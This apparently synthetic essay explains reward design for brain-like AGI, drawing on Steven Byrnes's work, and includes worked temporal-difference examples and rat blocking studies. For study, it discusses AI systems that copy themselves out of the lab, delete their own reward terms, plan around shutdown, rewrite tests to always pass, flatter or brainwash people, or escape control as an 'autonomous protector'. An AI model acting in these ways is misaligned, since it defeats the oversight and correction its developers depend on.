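# Designing reward signals for brain-like AGI beyond copying human instincts

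## What a reward designer controls in a brain-like system

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that rates how things are going, and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely. The code that computes the reward is called the reward function. For a chess program, it can be a single line that gives one point for a win and nothing otherwise.

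Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI that could do the things people do with their minds, from inventing technologies to running companies. A brain-like AGI would use learning algorithms similar to those the human brain uses within a lifetime. The brain seems to learn partly by reinforcement, so a brain-like AGI would need a reward function, which a programmer would have to write. Evolution produced the human equivalent, a set of innate drives that make pain bad and food good for the hungry. A programmer could try to copy these drives or invent ones that no animal has ever had. Either way, the programmer has to predict what the machine will want after a long period of learning from that reward function.

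Much of the writing on this problem, and most of the vocabulary below, comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies brain algorithms and AI safety as a research fellow at Astera. Since 2022 he has maintained an online series called *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*.

### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, a post from that series last revised in January 2026, Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they start out with any knowledge. In his account, the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum do not. Their outputs are random early in life and become useful only as experience adjusts billions or trillions of connections. He calls these parts, which make up more than 90% of the brain's volume, the learning subsystem. The rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. The genome gives it specific rules, such as to produce goosebumps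 when the body is cold, or to produce hunger, make eating rewarding and slow growth when food is short. The steering subsystem also sends reward signals to the learning subsystem.

The division explains how similar machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run roughly the same learning algorithm, but the squirrel's brainstem sends a reward for burying nuts and the human's sends one for, say, social status. (Byrnes admits that he is oversimplifying.)

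Byrnes rejects the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 70s, which placed newer and cleverer layers over a reptilian core, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all the layers. In his model both subsystems are very old, though the model is his own synthesis and not a consensus view. He reports that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the learning cortex and striatum, fills 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 51% of a chicken's and 22% of a frog's. These figures fit the idea that flexible behaviour requires a large learner, but they don't show that the learner starts out blank.

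The most useful detail for a reward designer is that animals process sensory input in two places. Visual signals go to the visual cortex and also to the superior colliculus, in the brainstem. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird of prey, and the mouse's brainstem has a detector for such blobs that connects directly to the circuit for running away. The genome could not have used the visual cortex for this, because the cortex learns its patterns from experience, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will come to represent "bird overhead", or whether any will.

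Like the genome, a programmer has to specify rewards before training starts. The system's concepts of honesty, debt or "my supervisor" form during training, in places nobody can predict. So the reward code can refer directly only to what it can detect by itself, such as a button press, a bank balance or a shape in a camera image. Referring to anything more abstract takes an extra mechanism.

### One turn of the loop

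The learning subsystem of a brain-like AGI would contain a world-model, a planner and a value function. The world-model is the store of learned concepts and predictions. The value function is a learned estimate of how good a thought or plan is; textbooks on reinforcement learning call it the critic. They work together like this:

1. The planner draws on the world-model to form a thought, for instance a plan to vacuum the hall.
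2. The value function gives the thought a score.
3. If the score is poor, the planner drops the thought and forms another. If the score is good, the thought persists and the system acts on it.
4. The reward function computes a reward from the situation that results.
5. The learning algorithm compares that reward with the earlier score and corrects the value function.

The world-model also learns, from its errors in predicting sensor data. When people in this field write that such a system "wants" something, they mean that its value function gives high scores to thoughts that contain that thing, and they are making no claim about feelings.

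Step 5 needs a rule. The usual one is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton analysed in 1988. Write V for the value function's score, r for the reward, and γ (gamma) for a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The reward prediction error is the reward that just arrived, plus the future reward the system now expects, minus the reward it expected a moment ago. If things go exactly as the value function predicted, the error is zero and causes no learning.

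In the simplest version, V is a weighted sum over the concepts in the world-model. Each concept has an activity, which measures how strongly the current thought involves it, and a weight, which measures how much value it carries. After each step:

change in weight = learning rate × error × activity

A cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 when a floor sensor reads "clean", with γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. As it is about to vacuum the hall, two concepts are active: vacuuming (activity 1, weight 0.5) and the owner being at home (activity 0.5, weight 0.2). V(now) is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The robot vacuums and gets the reward, and its next thought has a value of 0.5.

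error = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.85

The weight on vacuuming rises by 0.1 × 0.85 × 1 = 0.085, to 0.585. The weight on the owner's presence rises by 0.0425, although it did nothing to clean the floor. The same thought would now score about 0.71. If the sensor had not responded, the error would have been −0.15 and both weights would have decreased slightly.

Value also passes from a thought to the one before it. Suppose the preceding thought, fetching the vacuum cleaner, scores 0.2 and earns no reward of its own. On the next round its error is 0.9 × 0.71 − 0.2, about 0.44, so fetching the machine gains value because it leads to something that already has value. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which Sutton gives as the earliest and best-known use of the method, did the same with board positions. It used the difference between the scores of two successive positions to correct the score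 of the earlier one.

A real system would replace the weighted sum with a large neural network. Byrnes claims only that brains do something like temporal-difference learning. But the arithmetic is still a fair guide to the logic. The designer sets only r, γ and the learning rate, and the system learns the weights from experience.

### Plans run ahead of rewards

In this loop, the system makes its choice at step 3, and the reward function acts only at step 4. This order hardly matters for a familiar action, because the value function has already learned from the rewards of many similar occasions. For a new plan without that history, the system decides whether to go ahead using the value function's guess, which the reward function can correct only for next time.

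If the system misjudges a new route to the charger, it loses a few minutes. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes two plans for which the correction comes too late: sending a copy of the system's own software out of the lab, and editing the reward function. The reward code might assign either a terrible score, but by the time it would do so, the copy has left or the original code no longer exists.

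Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. Many people refuse a drug they have never tried because they don't want to become addicts. Their reward function would rate the drug as excellent if they took it, but their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score, and the value function determines what they do. An alcoholic may go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant and so in effect changes the reward to agree with their values. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but an engineer who had written the reward function and relied on it to determine the person's behaviour would see an agent that had altered the design.

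*RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, which Byrnes published on 27 July 2026, describes a worse version of this problem. In most designs of this type, a term in the reward function that has never fired has no influence on what the system wants. If a designer includes a large penalty for injuring people and nothing in training ever triggers it, the penalty will not have changed any weights. A system capable of editing its own code could then delete the term, and its value function would not rate the deletion as bad.

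Better planning makes this worse. Byrnes explains in *The technical alignment problem* that the value function scores a new idea by matching parts of it to older thoughts with recorded rewards. This matching is least reliable for new ideas, which are what people want from AGI.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

A reward design can go wrong in the code or in the learning, and researchers have a name for each.

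Specification gaming is earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. It happens because the reward code rewards the wrong thing. Byrnes retells a case that Lehman and colleagues collected in 2018, in which a graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm, which selects programs by their results, to evolve a player for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The resulting player requested moves extremely far away, which crashed the opposing program and won the game by default. This met the objective, which was to win. A more current example is a coding system that gets points for passing tests and replaces the tests with code that always reports success.

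Goal misgeneralization happens when a learned desire matches the reward in training but departs from the designer's aim in new situations. It can happen even when the reward code is good, because many value functions fit the same history of rewards but assign different values to situations that have not come up yet. For example, a history of penalties for lying fits both "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad".

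A designer can distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by running the reward code on the bad outcome. If the code gives a high reward, the failure is specification gaming. If it gives a low reward and the system went ahead anyway, the value function set the plan's value too high, and the failure is goal misgeneralization. Much of the literature calls these "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment", respectively.

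Byrnes argues that even after writing good code, a designer should not try to make the value function as accurate as possible. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would give a very high score to seizing control of the reward signal, a failure known as wireheading. He instead considers an update good if it brings the value function closer to what the designer intended, even when some other update would have predicted reward better. A designer may therefore sometimes want to block learning that would improve reward prediction.

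A system can represent its designer's intention accurately in its world-model while its value function gives that intention no weight. This is because the update rule uses the number that the code returned, and no step in the loop refers to what the designer meant. Newcomers to the subject often object that a really intelligent machine would understand the designer's intention, and Byrnes agrees that it would. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander in which aliens prove that they created humanity and explain that they meant people to eat their children. People would understand the aliens' intention and refuse to adopt it.

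### What there is to set

So the designer works on a system whose motives will form out of reach, and has four things to adjust:

- **The reward code.** This covers which events earn or lose reward, how much each one counts, and what information the code may read.
- **The training environment.** The value function learns only from situations that occur. In a well-known boat-racing game, a program learned to circle in flames collecting points and never finished the course. A designer could respond by rewarding progress along the course, or could leave the reward alone and remove the items that the boat was collecting.
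- **The learning rates.** These fix how far one error moves a weight. At a rate of zero, the system's desires freeze as they are.
- **The timing.** A reward term or a learning process can run early and stop later, or run only in certain situations.

The reward code offers the most freedom. Byrnes thinks some drives may be necessary for general intelligence, with curiosity his main candidate. He considers the remaining human drives, including those behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, optional for intelligence, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and can still master science and carry out elaborate plans. This is a reasonable argument that a machine could be capable without being kind. If so, developers could build a capable machine without working out how to make it kind.

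His last group is any other drive a programmer might invent, such as one to raise a company's bank balance or design a better solar cell. He expects developers to try these first because they are easy to write and would work well for a while. He thinks the bank-balance drive would fail catastrophically once the system was able to hack the bank. But he would not be surprised if some invented drives turned out to be very good for safety, and he says the task is to find them.

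Searching for reward functions automatically looks hopeless. Evolution arrived at human drives by testing enormous numbers of brains. Byrnes cites a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra which, by his conversion, puts the computation involved at about a quadrillion times what it would take to train GPT-5. Developers can afford only a few large training runs. They can let a computer tune the last few numbers in a reward function, but a person has to write the rest.

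Designers today fix bad first attempts by training the system, watching it, switching it off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes accepts that this works now and expects it to keep working for some time. But it depends on the designer being able to see the fault and on the system not planning around the off switch. A skilled planner would plan around a likely shutdown as it would any other obstacle.

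### Will AGI be brain-like?

The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are large language models, which do not have this structure. They first learn to imitate a huge body of mostly human writing by predicting the next piece of text. Developers then train them with a good deal of reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with checkable answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the move towards reinforcement learning to after 2023, when the enormous growth in text-prediction training had largely ended. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a post in another introductory series on AI alignment, says that a language model has no separate planner, world-model or value function, and that its habits of pursuing goals come from human text. The same post counts the separate value function as an advantage of the brain-like design,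 since it gives researchers one identifiable place where the goals are.

Language models already do research-level mathematics. In 2026 they refuted two long-standing conjectures, the unit distance conjecture in geometry and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and they have since proved harder theorems. Given these results, why plan for a different kind of machine?

Byrnes begins his answer with the sources of language models' abilities. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, from 24 July 2026, he estimates that even if reinforcement took half of the computing effort, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model. He illustrates this with made-up figures, counting each doubling of the chance of success at a task as one bit. Imitation might raise a random network to a 0.1% success rate, a gain of 322 bits, and reinforcement might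 then raise it to 90%, a gain of about 10 bits. He grants that those last 10 bits make an enormous practical difference.

Readers raised some good objections in the comments. One noted that most of the information a model gets from imitation is trivia, while goals and habits of reasoning take up very little space and matter far more. Byrnes basically agreed. Another asked why companies would spend a fifth or more of their computing on reinforcement if it did so little. A 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues also reports tasks that a model solved after reinforcement but that the original model failed however often it tried. Byrnes suspects that those tasks have many steps. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each one right 10% of the time will in practice never succeed, while one that gets each right 95% of the time will succeed about a third of the time. If he is right,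 reinforcement made the model more reliable at steps it could already take and didn't teach it new ones. His explanation is plausible, but he says he only skimmed the paper.

Even if Byrnes is right about the bits, his claim is about where today's abilities came from, and it does not follow that language models will stop short of AGI. He bases that forecast on a separate opinion, which he states without defending, that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever". He points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours or less, and argues that reinforcement learning does nothing comparable for language models. He adds that mathematicians can follow the new machine results using concepts they already have. A commenter replied that Go has properties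 that few other fields share. Byrnes was writing in July, and the harder theorems proved since then have made his case more difficult to argue, though the newer proofs may also be built from existing ideas.

He holds a minority position. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, a podcast interview, Shapira introduces him as unlike most AI safety researchers, who focus on current language models. Some people who build AI are also pursuing other approaches. He lists David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, Richard Sutton's Oak Lab and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs as efforts to reach AGI through reinforcement learning or planning, and Numenta and his own employer among those that start from the brain. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agrees with prominent researchers who expect powerful AI to consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disputes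 their belief that they know, at least in outline, how to make such agents safe. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could possibly take less time or more.

If Byrnes is wrong about the route to AGI, writing a reward function from scratch becomes less urgent, but some of the problem remains. He argues that language models get much of their decency from imitation and that each additional round of reinforcement learning weakens it, though nobody knows how quickly. To the extent that developers keep adding reinforcement learning, they will also need to know what goals a reward produces in a system.

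## Choosing what the system should want

Before writing reward code, a designer has to decide which desires it should produce. The best-known reward function that produces kindness is the human one. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes proposes starting from it by finding out how innate drives lead some people to compassion and respect for rules, then adapting the mechanism for a machine.

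### What human drives show

Byrnes argues that a reward function can lead to wisdom and kindness, because humans have innate social drives and at least a few of them turn out wise and kind. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he argues more starkly that if people can build something that leads to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and that if people can't, humanity is in trouble whatever the AGI is like.

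The same drives also lead to cruelty. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces both compassion and spite. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward. When Alice pays attention to Bob, the kind she gets depends on whether she sees him as a friend and whether he is thinking about her.

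| | Bob is not thinking about Alice | Bob is thinking about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: his happiness feels good to her | Approval Reward: his good opinion of her feels good |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: his suffering feels good to her | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with him feels good |

The circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says it needs much more experimental data. If he is right, a programmer could remove the bottom row by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". He argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) that an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough. But the circuit works partly by briefly simulating what the other person feels, and a system that lacks an emotion may simulate it badly. He concedes that a designer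 might have to leave in a little spite, perhaps only during training. The top row also has drawbacks, since Approval Reward drives status-seeking as well as good manners.

Even a perfect copy of human drives would not guarantee a humane machine, because those drives operate in a human body, at human speed, among people of roughly similar power. If an AGI matched people in every respect, a designer could predict its behaviour by watching people. Byrnes explains in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that it won't match, because it will probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, it might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain can hold, and neuroscientists are unlikely to work out every relevant circuit. So the designer needs a theory of how innate drives and experience combine to form a person's morals, and nobody has one.

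Raising the machine in a loving family would not fill the gap, because a good upbringing can only bring out what the innate drives make possible. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees this way, and some of those people have lost limbs. Byrnes also expects the effects of upbringing to fade, because a brain-like AGI never stops learning and will settle into whatever suits it in the real world, much as grown children do after moving to a distant city. He makes an exception for an AGI that takes irreversible actions or edits its own code early on, since it could lock in its childhood desires.

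### Sympathy Reward and forced bliss

Sympathy Reward is positive when someone a person regards as a friend seems to feel pleasure, and negative when the friend seems to feel displeasure. Thinking about the friend is enough to trigger it, so good news about a friend abroad triggers it too. It is weaker for people who seem unimportant.

Over time, this reward teaches the system to want others to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. This desire is consequentialist, meaning it is about how the world ends up, and a capable planner will search for any means of satisfying it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes describes how "it's good if the human is happy" turns into a project of making the human's happiness as probable as possible. Drugging people by force would then score very well, because the reward depends on how people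 feel and not on what they asked for. In the extreme case, the system straps everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replaces humanity with whatever matter feels the most pleasure.

Byrnes thinks the same pull exists in humans. Sympathy gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and historically it was a motive for lobotomies. Most people don't do such things, because Approval Reward gives them an opposing motive to respect what others want and to be proud of doing so.

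A designer could try weakening Sympathy Reward. Byrnes reasons that it would lead to forced bliss if it were extremely strong and do nothing if it were close to zero, so some strength in between should influence the AGI without overriding everything else. He grants that this argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he also worries that an AGI with a moderate desire for bliss and a desire to follow social norms would gradually shift the norms until they allowed bliss. By July he had a partial answer, which is that an AGI that cared about norms and could plan ahead would notice that it was changing them and object. He now regards the slow drift as a real risk that a good balance of drives might avoid.

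*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers another account of human kindness, in which people enjoy doing what they expect others, even strangers, to prefer. A machine with that drive would have no reason to drug someone who had refused. But it could change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Byrnes points out that even true information can change what a person wants, so a ban on influencing preferences would rule out ordinary conversation.

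### Whose feelings count

Sympathy Reward also requires a way to decide whose feelings matter, the group philosophers call the moral circle. The circle can wrongly exclude people, as slaveholders' did, or wrongly include things such as teddy bears. Byrnes's real-life example of wrong inclusion is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. An AGI whose circle excluded people might care about them as little as people care about bacteria, and one whose circle was too wide might give teddy bears resources that people needed.

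Byrnes thinks that innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch largely determine whom people care about, while experience and culture shape the less central cases. For example, someone who thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them once their friends do. Programmers already know how to build detectors for faces and speech. Byrnes's gut feeling is to tune an AGI to care directly only about people, and to let animals benefit to the extent that people want them to. He adds that people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice, so farm animals would get little protection.

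Even with good detectors, Sympathy Reward gives whoever has it a motive to change who counts as deserving sympathy. Watching a friend suffer is unpleasant. Helping ends the unpleasantness, but so does looking away, or deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, or actually doing fine. Strengthening the reward strengthens the motive for all of these. Byrnes thinks people look away less often than this would suggest partly because they like to see themselves as compassionate, and partly because anxiety draws their attention back.

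One reader of the July notes raised the possibility that an AGI's concern for people could fade with distance. It could care a good deal about its own country and only faintly about everyone else, without ever treating a foreigner as an object.

### Two kinds of plan

Byrnes's 2025 review describes two ways to give an AGI good motives, and he thinks both have severe problems.

A designer following the first plan installs a desire directly by attaching value to a concept the system has already learned, such as being subservient, obeying the law or inventing a better solar cell. Byrnes's main worry is that the system goes on learning afterwards. A desire to obey the law is fairly clear for a system that knows only ordinary legal disputes, but much less clear once the system has invented technologies that no legislator imagined. He is also uneasy that no agent has ever had a motive like this,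 so there is no experience to draw on.

A designer following the second plan writes a reward function based on human social drives and lets the desires grow from it. Byrnes worries that these drives may have good effects only in an agent that, for as long as it exists, runs at human speed inside a human society with some balance of power. He says he is honest partly because the thought of lying makes him imagine being caught, and a superintelligence might see no chance of being caught. The abstract of *Alignment is social* gives this worry some support. It describes getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies. If that is right, a programmer who copied the drives without the society would copy only part of what makes people behave well.

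Byrnes replies to himself that he hates being caught lying even by people who wouldn't mind, and hardly minds annoying people with an opinion he is sure of. He concludes that what he really cares about is being honest and correct, and that such a motive could survive a huge imbalance of power if a designer set it up properly. His evidence is one person's introspection, and he has never had that much power.

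He came to see the two plans as points on a spectrum. A designer can combine them, for instance by adding social drives to a task-focused AGI as a safeguard against wild behaviour. By July 2026 he was much more pessimistic about direct installation.

### Why the target has to be simple

Many people would like to give an AGI a goal such as "do what an idealized version of us would want, if we knew more". Byrnes says he doesn't know how to install such a goal. He has ideas only for goals that are single or concrete concepts, that some immediate signal can check, or that involve people's feelings.

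The learning loop suggests a reason. A system that has watched many people will have a concept of someone being pleased, which an engineer might be able to find and label, and people are visibly pleased many times a day. The system never observes an idealized humanity, so no event could trigger a reward based on it, and the system may have no single concept for it.

A concept also has to keep its meaning as the system gets smarter. Byrnes argues that the everyday idea of manipulation relies on picturing free will as an uncaused source of choices. In this view, Bob has manipulated Ahmed if Ahmed's action traces back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's own. But an AGI that modelled people very well would see causes behind every choice, so its desire not to manipulate anyone might no longer have a definite meaning.

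The simple targets are dangerous when a system pursues them ruthlessly. An AGI that wants people to be pleased with its answers in the short term will tell them what they like to hear. One that wants them to be pleased in the long run has a reason to seize power and brainwash them. So Byrnes wants a system with some concern for the future and some pride in behaving well now.

### Four candidates

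In the July notes, Byrnes judges possible targets by whether anyone could build them, whether they would reduce the danger from other people's AIs, and whether people would accept them.

His second test depends on a scenario in which one team already has a brain-like AGI, training is cheap, efforts to pause AI have failed, and other teams are at most a year or two behind. In that case, a safe AGI that cures cancer would not remove the main danger, because the next team's AGI may not be safe.

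| Target | Can it be built? | Does it reduce the danger from other AIs? | Will people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth-seeking adviser** | Perhaps; he has a vague idea how | Only if people believe it and act | Yes, quite easily |
| **Solver of one bounded problem** | No easier than the adviser | He knows of no problem that would be enough | Not if the plan sounds extreme |
| **Autonomous protector** | Harder than the adviser | Yes | Probably |
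| **Corrigible assistant** | Harder than the adviser | Doubtful | He gives no verdict |

The adviser would read everything, try to work out what to do about dangerous AI, and explain its conclusions to people. Byrnes calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He would try to produce it by making confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, hoping that it comes to take pride in sharing the truth. This is his favourite option, although he also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

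People sometimes suggest whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer, as the bounded problem. Without existing brain scans, Byrnes thinks the AGI would have a couple of years at best to invent something like injectable nanobots that record trillions of synapses. If emulation were a good plan, the adviser could recommend it.

The autonomous protector would almost certainly escape human control and then stop dangerous AIs, either with superior technology or by breaking the law. Byrnes is confident it could succeed. It would also decide the whole future, so its idea of goodness would have to be exactly right. Byrnes expects people to accept the plan without understanding it, because "an AGI that wants a great future" sounds appealing and its builders may not expect it to take over.

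A corrigible assistant would help people with whatever they were already doing and accept their corrections. Byrnes objects that few people are working on protection from superintelligence, so few would use the assistant for that. He also thinks the assistant would flatter people if it wanted their immediate approval, and brainwash them if it wanted their eventual approval. Even pride in being helpful would lead to flattery, because most people don't consider it helpful to keep challenging someone who is mistaken.

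The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, defends a goal close to the corrigible assistant. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse opportunities to go rogue. He points out that even a perfectly benevolent protector takes over the world, and that its values have to be exactly right because it will pursue them so hard. An AI that reliably refuses to seize power can be safe even if its other motives are strange or flawed. He admits that strange motives would be harder to predict in new situations, and that an AI with any long-term goals might find a harmful way to pursue them that its scruples don't forbid.

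Carlsmith is considering today's methods, in which a model learns human concepts such as honesty from text very early. He also expects AIs of middling ability to do much of the work of making later ones safe. Byrnes assumes a learner that starts from nothing and rivals who are months away. If there were more time, or if people could check the assistant's most useful work, Carlsmith's target would look much better than it does in the table.

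### Can people use the adviser's advice?

Byrnes himself doubts that people would believe an adviser with frightening conclusions. The adviser might earn trust by being right about forecasts or mathematics, but if it were also superhumanly persuasive, it could convince people of almost anything, including a mistake.

A designer could not make the adviser indifferent to what people end up thinking, either. Byrnes argues that nobody explains a new and unintuitive idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. The adviser would therefore have to plan how to change people's beliefs, and Byrnes has found no definition that separates good counsel from manipulation. The adviser also has to care about the future enough to work on the right things, but not so much that it escapes and becomes the protector. Byrnes thinks this balance is possible because some people seem to have it.

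Another reader asked what motivates truth-seeking people, and suspected a subconscious calculation about status. Byrnes answered that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. He admits, though, that the adviser resembles him and that he may like it because it is familiar.

One commenter suggested doing without the love of truth. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have developed the idea of training AIs to be so averse to risk that they prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied with a toy example. Another company's AI will destroy everything unless someone stops it. The adviser can rebel, with probability *p* of ending up in charge, or it can give honest advice, with probability *q* that people accept it and the danger passes. Failure means catastrophe in both cases, which counts as zero. Writing *u*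 for how much the system values an outcome, honest advice is better only if

*q* × *u*(danger passes) > *p* × *u*(in charge)

The system values being in charge more than being safe, so *q* has to be larger than *p*, however much it dislikes risk. Byrnes sets *p* at 50% and doubts that people would accept the right plan that often. For a weak system, *p* is tiny and the scheme looks much better. The commenter proposed letting the AI act without human approval, which would bring *q* close to 1. Byrnes answered that such an AI would already be out of control and would have no reason to care about a payment when it could take what it wanted.

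## How a reward becomes a desire for something in particular

Reward code outputs a number, so it cannot refer to any of the targets in the last section. A process called credit assignment determines which of the system's concepts gain or lose value when the reward arrives. A designer who wants the system to like one thing and not another has to predict which concepts the reward will affect.

Byrnes says that, to a first approximation, whatever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit. He retells a story about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she had found true love, and came down with the flu that evening. This crude process makes mistakes, but a designer can predict some of them. The update rule given earlier multiplies the learning rate, the error and the concept's activity, so a concept gains nothing if it is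 inactive or if the system already expected the reward.

### The concept has to exist and be active

A concept missing from the world-model has no activity, so no reward can give it value. Byrnes compares this to asking someone whether they liked their boyfriend a year before they first became aware of him. They will say no, even if they would have liked him had they thought of him. In the same way, a reward meant to teach honesty will teach something else if it fires before the system has a concept of honesty. Byrnes would therefore let the system learn a lot about the world first, for instance from videos. Even then, its concept may not match the designer's. People have concepts such as "ghost" that correspond to nothing real, and a machine may divide up the world in ways that are harder to spot.

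What the brain credits or blames also depends on timing. If someone punches a man in the back while he is thinking about last night's television, his brain has to bring the punch into his thoughts before it assigns the blame. Otherwise he will expect back pain whenever he thinks of the programme. Byrnes believes brains mostly get this order right. Nausea has evolved to produce an aversion to tastes from a few hours earlier, which is roughly how long bad food takes to act. Neurons in the taste area of the cortex stay in a special state for several hours after firing, and the brain assigns the blame to those neurons. One of Byrnes's readers has a brother who used to like mushrooms but has hated them ever since he ate some at a restaurant and then got carsick on a mountain road.

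Rats easily learn that a sound predicts a shock or that a taste predicts vomiting, but not that a sound predicts vomiting or that a taste predicts a shock. Byrnes suspects that the part of the brain that predicts nausea receives taste signals but no sound signals. A programmer could likewise give part of the value function input from only some of the world-model. That would speed up learning and rule out some mistakes, but concepts outside that input could never gain value in that part.

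Credit can also reach thoughts that nobody meant to change. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines upgrading a man called Ned so that a bad outcome adjusts connections throughout his brain. Ned goes camping in the outback, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The experience makes camping there less appealing, as intended, but it also makes him less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound and less likely to recognise a spider. The loop described earlier reduces the danger to recognition, because reward errors there adjust the value function while the world-model learns from its own prediction errors, but the value function could still learn that looking is unpleasant.

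### The concept has to keep predicting the reward

Suppose a supervisor presses a button half the time, in a laboratory where the lights are always on. Each press delivers a reward of 1, and there is no reward without a press. The concepts of the button press and the lights both start with a weight of 0 and have an activity of 1 when present. The learning rate is 0.1, and we can ignore later rewards.

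After the first press, the lights and the press each have a weight of 0.1. The next time, the lights are on but there is no press. The system predicts a reward of 0.1, gets none, and lowers the lights' weight to 0.09. Over many rounds, the press's weight approaches 1 and the lights' weight approaches 0, because only those weights predict the reward correctly both with and without a press.

A commenter on Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* doubted that a system trained this way would want the real button pressed, since it might instead want something that merely resembled a press. Byrnes answered that the system might well try to get other red buttons pressed, but it would be disappointed each time and would soon learn which one mattered. This answer assumes that the system keeps learning in use and that its mistakes are reversible. It also fails when two things always occur together, such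 as finishing a task and appearing to have finished it, because the system is then never disappointed in a way that teaches it the difference.

### The concept must not be redundant

If one cue already predicts the reward, a second cue that appears with it may learn nothing. Psychologists call this blocking. Suppose the button press has reached a weight of 1, and a green lamp now lights up at every press. The expected reward is 1 + 0 = 1 and the actual reward is 1, so:

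error = 1 − 1 = 0

The lamp's weight stays at 0 however many times the system sees it. If only the order of training had been different, so that the lamp and the press appeared together from the start with equal activity, they would have shared the error equally and each would have ended up with a weight of 0.5.

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, found the effect in experiments on fear in rats. He trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, then played a noise or switched on a light for three minutes before giving them a brief shock. A frightened rat presses the bar less. His suppression ratio divides the presses during the cue by the total presses during the cue and the three minutes before it, so 0.50 means no fear and 0 means the rat stopped pressing. He tested each group of 8 to 20 rats with the light alone.

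| Training before the test | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise alone 16 times, then both together 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise alone 24 times, and never the light | 0.44 |
| Both together 8 times, then noise alone 16 times | 0.25 |
| Noise alone 16 times, then both together 8 times with a shock four times as strong | 0.14 |

Rats that already feared the noise were no more afraid of the light than rats that had never been shocked after it. They had noticed the light, because they pressed the bar a little more than before when it first appeared. Kamin concluded that an animal learns about a cue only if the shock surprises it. The stronger shock did surprise the rats, and it largely removed the block. In a companion paper, Kamin tripled the number of trials with both cues and still got 0.45. The block was partial, at 0.26, when the rats had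 only four early trials of noise alone.

Blocking became a standard test for theories of learning, and researchers reported it in people, rabbits, honey bees and snails. In 2016, *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues) described 15 experiments on mice and rats that failed to produce a robust effect. The last experiment exactly repeated, with high statistical power, a published study that had found the effect.

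Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that theorists already knew the effect depends on the details of the experiment. Ten of the 15 experiments had used two cues from the same sense, which animals may merge into one. In three others, even the control animals showed no fear of the test cue, so there was nothing to block. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues accepted the point about those three in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, but noted that other laboratories had found blocking with cues from one sense. They had disputed only that blocking was easy to get, not that it was real. Seraganian (2022) also blamed their practice of averaging over as many as ten test presentations in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, since fear fades once the shocks stop. But Kamin had reported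 that counting all four of his test presentations would not have changed his conclusions. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* later reported another failure, in healthy adults who navigated a virtual maze by landmarks.

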